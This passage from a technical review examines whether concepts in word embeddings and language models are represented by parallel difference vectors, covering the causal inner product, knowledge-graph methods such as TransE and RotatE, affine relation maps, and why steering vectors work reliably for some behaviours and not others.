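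Unexpectedly, the ordinary dot product also made most separable concepts nearly perpendicular in LLaMA-2. But it linked many other concepts to the change from common to rare words, and it did not show the connection between English–French and French–German. In Google's Gemma-2B, the causal inner product still reflected meaning, but the ordinary dot product did not.

They then tested the measurement sense on passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia. The direction from French to Spanish words separated the context vectors of the French passages from those of the Spanish passages, but the direction from male to female words did not. This is stronger evidence than another list of words would be, because the direction came from output vectors and the test used context vectors.

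The test of the intervention sense used texts written by ChatGPT-4 that end just before the word "king". Adding the male-to-female steering vector raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" but did not change the probability of "King" relative to "king". After "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely word and "king" fell out of the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely word under the strongest edit was "woman", followed by "queen".

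Testing many texts adds little to this evidence, because adding the same vector changes the odds of "queen" against "king" by the same factor after every text. The change in the log odds is the dot product of the added vector with queen − king, which doesn't depend on the text. The experiment can still show that a direction estimated from a list of gender pairs has a large enough effect on this particular pair.

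The edit also comes after the model has finished processing the text, so it affects only the choice of the next word. The proofs don't cover the earlier layers, where an added vector passes through further computation. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which steering a text's sentiment worked best in the middle layers.

### Random concepts are perpendicular too

In LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 0.016 from zero. A model's directions for gender and language could therefore be nearly perpendicular by chance.

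The causal inner product makes this more likely. Using it is equivalent to whitening the output vectors, which means rescaling the space until the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. Suppose almost all the variation was originally spread over ten dimensions. Two unrelated differences would then typically have a cosine of about 0.3 or −0.3. After whitening, its size could fall to about 0.016, even if the words' meanings played no part.

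Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, make this objection mainly to a follow-up paper. That paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal". Golechha and colleagues obtained similar results from random data and call the perpendicularity trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. An earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, reported that even sadness and joy were perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

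Park replied that the plot contained no information about the vector for joy, and calculated a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness. He agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines and added some. In one, he replaced each concept's parent with a random one. The step from "animal" to "mammal" was nearly perpendicular to the vector for "animal", but the corresponding cosine was not zero for random parents.

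Lee and colleagues consider this comparison uninformative. If the vectors for "mammal" and a random parent **r** are perpendicular, then

(mammal − **r**)·**r** = −|**r**|²

which can't be zero. With vectors of equal length, the cosine would be about −0.71 for purely algebraic reasons.

These objections weaken the evidence that the model separates concepts, but not the evidence that differences for the same concept align, since vectors in high dimensions are unlikely to align by chance. The objections also partly weaken the intervention experiment, because a random steering vector would also leave the odds of "King" against "king" almost unchanged. However, a random vector would be unlikely to make "queen" the most likely word.

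### Why next-word training could align differences

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) ask in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* why a model that only learns to predict the next word would have parallel differences. They treat each word as a list of two-valued concepts, as in the attribute model of Korchinski and colleagues. A text fixes some of the concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so the next word could be "king" or "queen".

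Texts that leave gender open can produce parallel differences in much the same way as the ratio condition does for word2vec. Suppose that the odds of female against male are the same for every pair of words after every such text. Then

**λ**·(queen − king) = **λ**·(woman − man)

for all these context vectors, and the two differences are equal within the subspace that the context vectors span. The condition holds if the concepts are independent, but Jiang and colleagues admit that it is too strict for real language. It fails, for example, if texts about rulers mention more men than other texts do.

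Their main contribution concerns texts that settle the gender. After such a text, a word of the wrong gender should have a probability of zero. The model can only approach zero by making the gap between the scores ever larger. For a difference **Δ** from a male to a female word, Jiang and colleagues simplify the training loss to

exp(−**Δ**·**f**) + exp(**Δ**·**m**)

where **f** and **m** are the context vectors of a text that requires a female word and one that requires a male word. Gradient descent, the usual method of training, reduces the loss in small steps. Each step adds a positive multiple of **f** to **Δ** and subtracts a positive multiple of **m**. Every pair of words receives additions in the same directions, and these eventually outweigh the differences the pairs started with. Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine between the differences of any two pairs approaches 1.

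For example, let **f** be (1, 0) and **m** be (−1, 0), and suppose two pairs start with opposite differences, (0, 1) and (0, −1). Training increases only the first coordinate of each difference. When the differences reach (3, 1) and (3, −1), their cosine is 0.8, and at (10, 1) and (10, −1) it is 0.98. But the steps shrink as the loss falls, so increasing the first coordinate from 3 to 10 takes more than a thousand times as long as increasing it from 0 to 3. The theorem describes training that never ends, so an actual training run can stop with the differences only partly aligned.

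Jiang and colleagues show that when training changes the context vectors as well, the difference between **f** and **m** also aligns with **Δ**, provided that the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long. This could explain why the ordinary dot product worked fairly well in LLaMA-2 even though the training objective doesn't determine the angles.

The proof covers one concept at a time. With several concepts, the result depends on the training texts. In an example with three concepts, Jiang and colleagues trained only on texts about the first two. The direction for the second concept then differed between the two values of the first, but did not change with the value of the third. Training on a wider range of texts removed this difference.

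In simulations with three to seven concepts and all possible combinations, the differences between output vectors had average cosines of 0.97 to nearly 1. Context differences matched output differences about as closely. Parallel differences also appeared when the concepts had random dependencies on each other, so the concepts don't have to be strictly independent.

The alignment in LLaMA-2 was much weaker than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues tested the link between the two kinds of vector by comparing the average difference between French sentences and their Spanish translations with the directions from Park and colleagues' word pairs. Matching language concepts aligned better than unrelated ones, as the theory predicts. Jiang and colleagues attribute the lower cosines to the complexity of real language and to concepts that may need more than one dimension, such as the days of the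 week, which can form a circle. The simulations show that the training can produce nearly parallel differences, but not how much of the weaker alignment in LLaMA-2 comes from this training.

### Twenty-eight pairs of languages

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, repeated much of Park and colleagues' analysis with more languages and newer models. They used four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance languages (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese), which make 28 language pairs. They also added three other concepts, including male–female, and tested Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The results below are for Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters.

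The counterfactual pairs were single-token words and their translations, taken from a bilingual dictionary or Google Translate. Marinov and colleagues again left each pair out when estimating the direction it was compared with. Male–female pairs separated cleanly from random differences. Most language pairs separated partly, and closely related languages, such as Dutch and Swedish, separated more weakly.

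Random differences are again an easy baseline to beat, so these directions may distinguish the languages without linking words to their translations. Adding the English-to-French direction to "house" could then give a French word other than *maison*.

Pairs of languages with no language in common were mostly close to perpendicular under the causal inner product. Marinov and colleagues concede that whitening can produce this result. In fact, eight unrelated clusters of words, one for each language, would be enough. If the average vectors of English, French, German and Spanish were all perpendicular to each other, then

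(French − English)·(Spanish − German) = 0

because all four products are zero. Marinov and colleagues therefore concentrate on the exceptions, which tended to follow known similarities between languages. When they projected French and Spanish passages from Wikipedia onto the direction from Italian to Portuguese, for example, the two sets separated to some extent, although neither language was involved in estimating it.

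They also report that the four Germanic languages form a tetrahedron, which they interpret as a sign of hierarchical structure. But any four points not in the same plane form a tetrahedron, and *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* found the same kind of shape for random concepts. The distances between the languages are more informative, since more similar languages were closer together.

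Adding the language directions to the context vector changed the odds of the target words as expected, and stronger edits mostly had larger effects. However, the edits gave only limited control over the text the model generated, and the results depended heavily on the context and on how words were split into tokens. A vector can raise the score of *maison* relative to "house" without making *maison* the most likely token, and a fluent French sentence requires the model to produce suitable French tokens many times in a row.

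## Relations that a single added vector cannot represent

The statistics of text can make the difference vectors for a relation such as male–female nearly equal. For some other relations, equal differences are impossible, regardless of the amount of training text or the number of dimensions. Simple algebra proves this for exact translations. But differences between trained vectors are only roughly parallel, and a program that answers with the nearest word doesn't have to land exactly on it, so it can still do well on tests of some of these relations.

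### Two cities in one state

Houston and Dallas are both in Texas. If the same vector **r** leads from every city to its state, then

Houston + **r** = Texas

Dallas + **r** = Texas

and subtracting one line from the other gives Houston = Dallas. An exact translation would therefore give all the cities in a state the same vector.

Roughly parallel differences leave more room. If both cities are at a distance L from Texas and the cosine between their differences is c, the distance between the cities is

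L √(2(1 − c))

If the vectors for two cities are each a distance L from the vector for Texas, and the cosine between their offsets from Texas is 0.99, the cities are only 0.14 L apart. With a cosine of 0.3, they are 1.18 L apart, which is further than either is from Texas.

Picking the nearest word helps too. Suppose the first of three coordinates separates states from cities, the second separates one state from another, and the third separates cities in the same state. Houston is at (0, 0, −1), Dallas at (0, 0, 1), Texas at (3, 0, 0) and Ohio at (3, 6, 0). Adding (3, 0, 0) to either city gives a point 1 unit from Texas and about 6 from Ohio, so the nearest word is Texas, the right answer, in both cases.

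In the other direction, subtracting (3, 0, 0) from Texas gives a point halfway between Houston and Dallas, which is part of why Linzen's reversed questions about states and cities were so hard.

### Marriages and months

Marriage is symmetric, so if A is married to B, then B is married to A. A single vector **r** representing marriage would have to satisfy both B = A + **r** and A = B + **r**. Substituting the first equation into the second gives A = A + 2**r**, so **r** is zero and the spouses have the same vector.

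If a researcher lists every married couple in both orders, each difference between the spouses' vectors appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the average is zero. Always listing the husband first could produce a shared direction, but it would run from male to female, which doesn't depend on who is married to whom. Synonyms and opposites have no natural order either. This may be one reason the group of BATS relations that includes them had the lowest concentration.

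A program can still score well on analogy questions about a symmetric relation. If **r** is zero, the program gives the word nearest to the question word, which for "hot" could well be "cold".

Months form a cycle. If **r** leads from each month to the next, twelve steps lead back to the start:

January + 12**r** = January

so **r** is again zero. In real vectors the twelve steps may all be different, but they form a closed loop and always add up to zero. The mean difference vector is therefore zero as well. If the steps are equally long, the average cosine between two of them is exactly −1/11, wherever the months lie.

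Here picking the nearest word doesn't solve the problem. Let **d**ᵢ be the actual step from month i to the next, and add some vector **r** to month i. The squared distances from the resulting point to the next month and to the previous month are

next: |**r**|² − 2**r**·**d**ᵢ + |**d**ᵢ|²

previous: |**r**|² + 2**r**·**d**ᵢ₋₁ + |**d**ᵢ₋₁|²

If we add up each line over all twelve months, the terms with 2**r** disappear because the steps sum to zero, and the two totals are equal. So the point can't be closer to the next month than to the previous one all twelve times, and at least one answer will be wrong or tied. But there may be only one such answer. If the months lie in order along a straight line, the same vector is right for eleven of them and fails only for December. Accuracy would then be 92% even though the vectors don't represent the cycle.

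### When training imposes the translation

TransE, which Bordes and colleagues introduced in 2013, is trained to produce the parallel differences that arise in word2vec as a by-product. It learns a vector for every entity and every relation in a knowledge graph, a database of facts such as "Paris, capital of, France". For this fact, training moves Paris + **r**, where **r** is the vector for "capital of", closer to France. For false facts, created by swapping in random entities, training moves the sum of the first entity and the relation further from the second entity.

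The failures of TransE are therefore failures of translation itself. Suppose the vectors of two spouses differ by **d**, and the database lists the marriage in both orders. The squared errors add up to

|**d** − **r**|² + |−**d** − **r**|² = 2|**d**|² + 2|**r**|²

This is zero only if **r** and **d** are both zero, so these facts pull spouses towards the same point, even if they have different jobs and birthplaces. In the same way, facts about Texas pull Houston and Dallas together.

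RotatE, a 2019 method by Sun and colleagues, replaces the addition with a rotation. It groups the coordinates in pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and turns each point around the origin by an angle that depends on the relation. A half-turn can represent marriage, since a second half-turn leads back to the first spouse. A 30-degree turn can represent the step from one month to the next. The differences between related points no longer have to be parallel. For example, a quarter-turn takes (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0), and these two steps are perpendicular.

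But a rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so it can't bring Houston and Dallas to the same point. An affine map can, because it multiplies the vector by a matrix **W** before adding a vector **b**. In the toy example, **W** can set the third coordinate to zero, and **b** can be (3, 0, 0). Both cities then land exactly on Texas, while a city at (0, 6, 1) lands on Ohio. The difference between the end point and the starting point **s** is

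(**Ws** + **b**) − **s** = (**W** − **I**)**s** + **b**

where **I** is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The difference depends on the starting point unless **W** equals **I**, in which case the map is a translation.

The table shows which relations each operation can represent exactly while keeping different items apart.

| Relation | Translation | Rotation | Affine map |
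|---|---|---|---|
| One to one (country–capital) | yes | yes | yes |
| Symmetric (marriage) | no | yes | yes |
| Cycle (next month) | no | yes | yes |
| Many to one (city–state) | no | no | yes |
| One to many (state–city) | no | no | no |

### A vector that turns China into Beijing

Language models seem to handle some one-to-one relations by something like adding a fixed vector. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied GPT2-Medium, a transformer with 24 layers. In each layer, an attention module and a feed-forward network each add a vector to the model's running state. Applying the model's final scoring step to this state after every layer shows which word ranks highest. When the model was asked for the capital of Poland, the top word was "Poland" in layer 18 and "Warsaw" after the feed-forward network in layer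 19.

Merullo and colleagues replaced the feed-forward outputs in layers 18 to 23 with the vector that this network had added, while the model read unrelated text. One text repeated "table mug free China" without mentioning capitals, and the inserted vector made "Beijing" the most likely next word.

Across the countries tested, the correct capital rose on average from about 10th place to 3rd, and it came first in 21.3% of cases. The vector had no real effect for about 37% of countries, and occasionally it led to the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Similar vectors put the capitalised form of a word first in 53.5% of cases and the past tense in 7.8%. Subtracting the capitalisation vector made words lower-case, as one would expect of a geometric translation. In the larger model GPT-J, capitalisation worked about as well, but the capital-city and past-tense effects were weaker.

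Merullo and colleagues tested six further tasks, some of them many-to-one or many-to-many, and found the mechanism only for one-to-one relations. The algebra is consistent with this result but doesn't fully explain it, because the toy Texas example shows that a single vector can be good enough for a many-to-one relation.

The model's running state also contains a lot of information unrelated to meaning. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) gives the example of "boat", which is lower-case, starts with "b" and rhymes with "coat". The paper reports that vector arithmetic in language models works only in a subspace that represents meaning. If so, tests on the full vectors may underestimate how well adding a vector works.

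### Estimating an affine map

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether an affine map can describe how GPT-J gets from a subject to an answer, for example from Miles Davis to "trumpet" after "Miles Davis plays the". They took the subject's vector **s** from a middle layer, and the vector **o** from which the model predicts the answer from the last layer. The layers in between compute a complicated function F, so **o** = F(**s**). Close to a particular subject **s**₀,

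F(**s**) ≈ F(**s**₀) + **W**(**s** − **s**₀) = **Ws** + **b**, with **b** = F(**s**₀) − **Ws**₀

The matrix **W**, called the Jacobian, gives the rate at which each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. It is the many-dimensional version of the slope of a curve. If a curve has a height of 10 and a slope of 2 at s = 3, its tangent there is 2s + 4, so b is 4.

A linear approximation calculated at one subject, such as Miles Davis, may not work for other musicians. Hernandez and colleagues therefore calculated **W** and **b** for eight subjects, averaged them, and tested the resulting map on new subjects. They also multiplied **W** by a constant (2.25 for GPT-J), because the averaged map's output changed too little from one subject to another. They did not fit **W** to the correct answers. It has almost 17 million entries (4,096 × 4,096), so it could fit eight examples perfectly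 and still be wrong about all others. Ordinary linear regression on the same number of examples did worse than their method.

Hernandez and colleagues measured how often the map and the full model predicted the same first token of the answer, a score they call faithfulness. They tested 47 relations, using only facts that GPT-J knew. For 48% of the relations, the map matched the model on more than half of the subjects. For companies and their chief executives, no linear method matched it more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J named 69 chief executives correctly. The relations with the lowest faithfulness tended to have names of people or companies as answers, and they suggest that the model can't encode so many possible answers linearly in a single layer.

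They also tried a translation, adding the average of **o** − **s** to each subject's vector, but it matched the model less often than the affine map for every type of relation. This is weaker evidence against translation than it seems, because **s** and **o** come from different layers, so the added vector would have to represent the relation and also make up for any change of coordinates between the layers. Merullo and colleagues avoided this problem by adding their vector in layers where the final scoring step could already decode both the country and its capital.

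Even if a translation can't represent the relation, adding a vector can change the answer. To make GPT-J predict that Miles Davis plays the guitar, Hernandez and colleagues took the output vector **o**′ of a guitarist, such as Cat Stevens, and added

**W**⁻¹(**o**′ − **o**)

to the vector for Miles Davis. (In practice they used an approximate inverse that ignores the weakest directions of **W**.) For almost all relations, these edits succeeded more often than the map matched the model's predictions.

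### Frequent relations and rare ones

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested whether a relation's frequency in the training text explains why an affine map works for some relations but not others. They used 24 factual relations and three models with public training data (GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo). They counted how often each subject and its object occurred in the same stretch of training text, and measured how often edits like the one for Miles Davis succeeded.

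On average, more than 90% of edits succeeded once the subjects and objects of a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times per pair for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. The OLMo thresholds held at eight points in training, from 41 billion tokens of text to 2 trillion. The success rate correlated more strongly with how often the pairs occurred together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) alone.

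These thresholds are averages for whole relations, and some relations below them also had good maps. Merullo and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes the effect, because showing that would have required training new models on altered text. Models are also more likely to know frequent facts, but a model can know the facts in a relation without representing it linearly. Given five examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but only 44% of the edits succeeded. Stars and their constellations had occurred together only about 21 times on average.

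Frequency was a weaker predictor in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) tested 28 relations and found a rank correlation of 0.46 between co-occurrence and faithfulness. The figures aren't directly comparable, because they measured faithfulness instead of edits and counted co-occurrences within whole documents. However, the extremes were similar. The map matched the model for 88% of capitals (from fewer than ten test countries), but for only 5% of chief executives and 7% of people's fathers.

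They found a better predictor of faithfulness that doesn't use the relation. They estimated which words the model was likely to produce after a neutral prompt about each subject, such as "France is known for", and checked how highly the model's answer to the actual question ranked among them. Across relations, this score had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness, and between 0.43 and 0.69 in six other models. A relation may therefore be easy to decode linearly mainly because the subject's vector already makes the answer likely.

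An affine map's faithfulness also depends on the number of possible answers. It was 92% for the relation between landmarks and their continents, which has an average of 189 landmarks per continent. This was far higher than predicted from the neutral prompt. Faithfulness was lower than predicted for relations whose answers are fathers, mothers or chief executives, where nearly every answer is different. Many-to-one relations, which a translation cannot represent exactly, can therefore be among the easiest for an affine map to approximate.

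A high score can also mislead because only the first token counts. For 54 of 91 people, the model's answer to which university they attended was "University". Two relations about years had perfect scores at first because the model and the map both predicted a space.

### How much of the map is an added vector?

Rohweder and colleagues also tested what each term of the affine maps contributes, using 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city, such as Australia. The model could produce both cities for each country, and the map for capitals gave the right capital for 12. They then replaced the term that depends on the country, **Ws**, with the corresponding term from the map for largest cities, but kept the vector **b** for capitals. The mixed map still gave the right capital for 12 countries, while **b** alone gave it for none.

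The two relations therefore seem to use nearly the same matrix, and the added vector determines which city the map returns. Each map is close to a shared transformation followed by a translation. But the map for largest cities fell from 12 correct answers to 8 when it used the matrix for capitals, and the map for capitals fell to 6 when it used a matrix from questions about currencies.

### Days and months in a circle

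A circle is the obvious way to represent a cycle such as the months. According to Lee and colleagues, Engels and colleagues (2025) found circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year in the middle layers of GPT2-small and Mistral 7B. If the twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle, the steps from January to February and from February to March are 30 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.87. The step from July to August is exactly opposite to the step from January to February. A researcher who compared only steps close together in the year would find a convincing shared direction, but adding that vector in the other half of the year would move backwards through the months.

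A circle still fits the weakest version of the claim, since all the differences lie in a plane. It contradicts what Lee and colleagues call the strong linear representation hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, but not the weak one, that some are. Their other exceptions include a spiral of numbers in three models that add two-digit numbers, and a recurrent network that represents a token's position by concentric layers. If the spiral is regular, like a spring, adding 1 to a number combines a rotation with a translation along the axis, and an affine map can do both.

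### Sentence changes as rotations

Many programs scale sentence vectors to length 1, which places them all on a sphere. Adding a fixed vector usually moves them off the sphere, and the direction of the same movement along its surface depends on the starting point. For example, north is a different direction through space in Paris than in Sydney.

In *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, Freenor and Alvarez (2025) therefore represent a change to a sentence, such as negation, as an arc along the sphere. For each pair of sentences, their method rotates the sphere to put the original sentence at a fixed reference point, then records the direction and length of the arc to the changed sentence. It averages these arcs over many pairs. To negate a new sentence, it rotates the average arc to start at that sentence's position, then follows the arc to its end.

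One study tested three embedding models on negation, politeness and turning statements into conditionals, in seven languages. GPT-4.5 wrote 1,000 sentence pairs for each change in each language. The average cosine similarity between the predicted vector and the changed sentence's actual vector was 0.79 for negation, 0.78 for conditionals and 0.76 for politeness.

The table compares this method with two others, one that uses a mean difference vector and one that applies a single rotation to the whole space, much as RotatE does. BLiMP contains English sentence pairs that differ in grammar, and SICK contains English sentence pairs related in meaning.

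| Method | BLiMP | SICK | Between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated journeys | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.74–0.89 |
| Mean difference vector | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.72–0.91 |
| Single rotation | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.25–0.62 |

The rotated journeys were hardly better than the mean difference vector. Elsewhere in the paper, Freenor and Alvarez report much lower SICK scores for their method, between 0.62 and 0.74, so a gap of 0.01 means little. Paired sentences in BLiMP are nearly identical, so their vectors may have a high cosine similarity before any method is applied.

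The comparison also doesn't include ordinary translation. Freenor and Alvarez calculated the mean difference vector along the sphere, so both leading methods follow its curve. They treat the tie between these methods as support for curved geometry over straight lines, but only a test against ordinary translation, with the result rescaled to length 1, could provide that support. For small changes, the results would probably be similar, since a short arc is almost straight.

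## Differences between whole-sentence activations

Researchers looking for a negation direction can write pairs of sentences that differ by a "not". Traits such as impatience have no fixed wording, so researchers look for them in activations, the vectors that a language model computes as it processes a text. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the chat version of the model that Park and colleagues tested, has 32 layers, and each layer produces an activation of 4,096 numbers for every token. The layers mix in information from earlier tokens, so the last token's activation can reflect the whole text.

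### From paired prompts to a steering vector

One common method, Contrastive Activation Addition, uses pairs of prompts that are identical except for the answer at the end. For example, a question offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. One copy ends with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with the letter of the patient one. The researcher runs the model on both, records the activation at the answer letter in a middle layer, and subtracts the patient activation from the impatient one. The average of these differences over a few hundred questions is the steering vector for impatience. When the model answers a new question, the researcher adds a multiple of this vector to the activation in the same layer. A negative multiple should make the model more patient.

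If the impatient answer is labelled B, the difference in activations also includes any difference between the letters "B" and "A". Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) assigned the letters at random so that this part would cancel in the average (*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*).

### An average that hides disagreement

An average always exists, even if the pairs have nothing in common. Suppose four pairs of prompts give these differences:

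| Difference | Length | Cosine with the average |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5 | 1 |
| (−3, 0) | 3 | −1 |
| (1, 4) | 4.12 | 0.24 |
| (1, −4) | 4.12 | 0.24 |

The differences average to (1, 0). One of them points opposite to this average, and two are almost perpendicular to it. Four copies of (1, 0) would have the same average, so the steering vector alone doesn't show whether the pairs' differences point in similar directions.

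### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors on Llama-2-7B-Chat and the larger Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, using 40 datasets, most of them about a model's personality, attitudes or potentially dangerous behaviour. For each question, they took the score of the answer that matches the behaviour and subtracted the score of the other answer, which gives the log odds between the two. They repeated this as they scaled the vector by seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a line to the results. A positive slope means the vector works as intended, and a negative slope means it has the opposite effect.

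In several datasets, the slope was negative for nearly half the questions. For some behaviours, including impatience, the questions formed two clusters with different slopes, so the average slope described neither cluster well.

The answer letters explained part of this variation. Llama was easier to steer when the matching answer was B on questions about accepting changes to its goals, and when it was A on questions about self-awareness. Random assignment had balanced the letters in the training data, but a model can still respond more strongly to the vector when a particular letter is the matching answer. The letters and the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

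The same behaviours tended to be easy to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Ease of steering therefore seems to depend more on the behaviours, or on the questions about them, than on one model's training.

### Agreement as a predictor

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tests whether the geometry of the differences explains why some behaviours are easier to steer, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets from the same collection. For each dataset, Braun calculated a steering vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. Braun measured directional agreement as the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector.

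Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way, and both rank correlations were statistically significant. Comparing the differences with their own average inflates the agreement very little, since even 250 unrelated differences would have a cosine of only about 0.06 with their average.

Braun's length measurements give a rough idea of how closely the differences agreed in direction. Individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones, where more of each difference cancelled in the average. If all the differences in a dataset are equally long, a ratio of 2 means an average cosine of 0.5 with the steering vector and about 0.25 between two differences. A ratio of 4 lowers these to 0.25 and about 0.06. By this estimate, even the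 most steerable behaviours have less parallel differences than English inflections in word2vec, where the average cosine between two differences was .295.

Shuffling the pairs matters less here than it did for countries and capitals. A steering vector only has to lead from one class of answers to another, so class-level parallelism is enough.

The choice of coordinates is also less of a problem here than in some other parts of the network. Yao and colleagues point out that one can transform the query and key vectors inside an attention module in compensating ways without changing what the model computes. Angles measured there therefore depend on more than what the model computes. These transformations don't affect the running state between layers, where Braun measured the cosines.

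Braun concludes that a behaviour is hard to steer when no single direction represents it well. But a dataset can also have low agreement because the behaviour changes the activation less than the answer's letter does, even if the behaviour has a perfectly consistent direction. Suppose that the matching answer always adds (1, 0) to the activation, and that the letter adds (0, 1.5) if it is B and (0, −1.5) if it is A. The difference is then (1, 3) when the matching answer is B and (1, −3) when it is A. Each of these has a cosine of only 0.32 with their average, (1, 0), even though that average is exactly the behaviour's direction.

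More data would not raise the agreement much. For most datasets, the average vector from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the one from 500 pairs. The average is stable in these cases, but it can still describe the individual pairs poorly.

### Overlapping groups of activations

Braun also measured how well the steering direction separates the two kinds of answer. The method projects the activations onto the line through the two group averages, then divides the distance between the averages by the spread within the groups (their standard deviation). If the averages are at −1 and 1 and the spread is 0.5, the result is 4. With bell-shaped distributions, about 2% of the activations are then on the wrong side of the midpoint. If the spread is 2, the result is 1 and about 31% are on the wrong side.

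Adding the steering vector shifts every activation by the difference between the two groups' averages. This moves one group's average onto the other's but doesn't reduce the spread within the group. Datasets with better separation were easier to steer, but separation was also correlated with directional agreement, so the two are not independent evidence.

For the less steerable datasets, the groups overlapped along the steering direction, but two standard classifiers found other directions along which they hardly overlapped or were fully separate. The activations may contain a clear distinction that the average does not capture, but the separation could also be an artefact, because Braun projected the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifiers. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can normally separate 1,000 points however they are labelled. Projecting new activations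 would be a better test.

Braun accepts that these correlations don't show what causes what. A consistent representation of the behaviour inside the model could produce both the agreement and the successful steering.

### Seven prompts and several directions

Braun next varied the prompts that produced the differences. A prompt could end with the answer, begin with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, include five example questions with answers, or combine these options. This allows seven combinations, since the two prompts in a pair need at least one of the options to differ. If the prompts didn't end with the answer, Braun recorded the activation of their last token, just before the model would answer.

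Vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in very different directions. The cosines between vectors from different prompt types ranged from 0.07 (nearly perpendicular) to 0.86. The most similar vectors came from similar prompts. The differences may arise partly because a model about to choose an answer has a different task from one that has just read the answer.

No prompt type was clearly better than the others. Averaged over all datasets, each type raised the odds of the matching answer, but the odds fell for 29% to 43% of the questions. In the six most steerable datasets, the odds fell for 9.5% to 22.5% of the questions, and the log odds rose by 2.12 to 3.15 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 8 to 23. In the six least steerable datasets, the odds fell for about half the questions.

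Behaviours that were easy to steer with one prompt type were mostly easy to steer with the others, with rank correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of types. Within a dataset, the questions that responded to steering differed much more between prompt types, and some of these correlations were negative. Vectors with similar average effects can therefore succeed on different questions. This is evidence against a unique direction for each behaviour, but it doesn't show that the vectors are interchangeable.

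In the prompt experiment, adding instructions or examples made the differences agree more in direction. With an instruction and no answer, a vector from ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector for most datasets. But these vectors did not steer consistently better, so directional agreement is also limited as a predictor of steering.

A likely explanation is that every pair in a dataset contrasts the same two instructions, so every difference contains the same contribution from their wording. If we add a third coordinate of 10 to each of the four differences in the table, their cosines with the new average are all between 0.92 and 0.93, even though the first two coordinates disagree as much as before. Directional agreement may therefore predict which behaviours are easy to steer when the prompt type is fixed, but a researcher can't use it to compare prompt types or assume that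 raising it will make steering more reliable.

Braun tested all the vectors on the same kind of prompt, which may have favoured the vectors from similar training prompts.

### Transfer to new prompts

In practice, people use steering vectors with prompts that differ from those that produced them. Tan and colleagues tested vectors under these conditions by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the user's message or in the system message, which sets general rules for the model. In some tests, the user's instruction contradicted the system message.

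Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompts were mostly still easy with the new ones. The rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But a rank correlation only compares the order of the datasets, so it doesn't reflect that the effects were smaller on average with the new prompts, particularly for Qwen.

Transfer tests are more demanding than tests on similar questions. Tan and colleagues note that a curved function looks almost straight in a small enough region, so a vector that works on similar inputs shows only that the representation is locally linear. If one direction represents a behaviour everywhere, it should also work when the prompt changes.

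Steering vectors transferred better between prompts that the unsteered model answered similarly. The correlations were weak (absolute values of 0.26 for Llama and 0.46 for Qwen), but the pattern is inconvenient because people usually want to steer a model towards something it wouldn't otherwise do.

All these results come from multiple-choice questions. A vector that changes the odds between two answer letters may have a different effect on a long answer. Braun also cites earlier work in which large multipliers made the text worse.

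### Edits that depend on the input

If a constant vector is too simple, the edit could depend on the activation. MiMiC, a 2024 method by Singh and colleagues, multiplies the activation by a matrix and then adds a vector. It chooses both so that the edited activations match the average and spread of activations that have the desired property. A nonlinear edit could also follow a bend in the region where the activations lie.

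Braun suggests that behaviours with low agreement need edits like these, but didn't test any. In an earlier paper on the same experiments, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues were unsure whether the findings would apply to methods that use a matrix. Matching the spread may not add much along the steering direction, because the two groups of activations already had similar shapes there.

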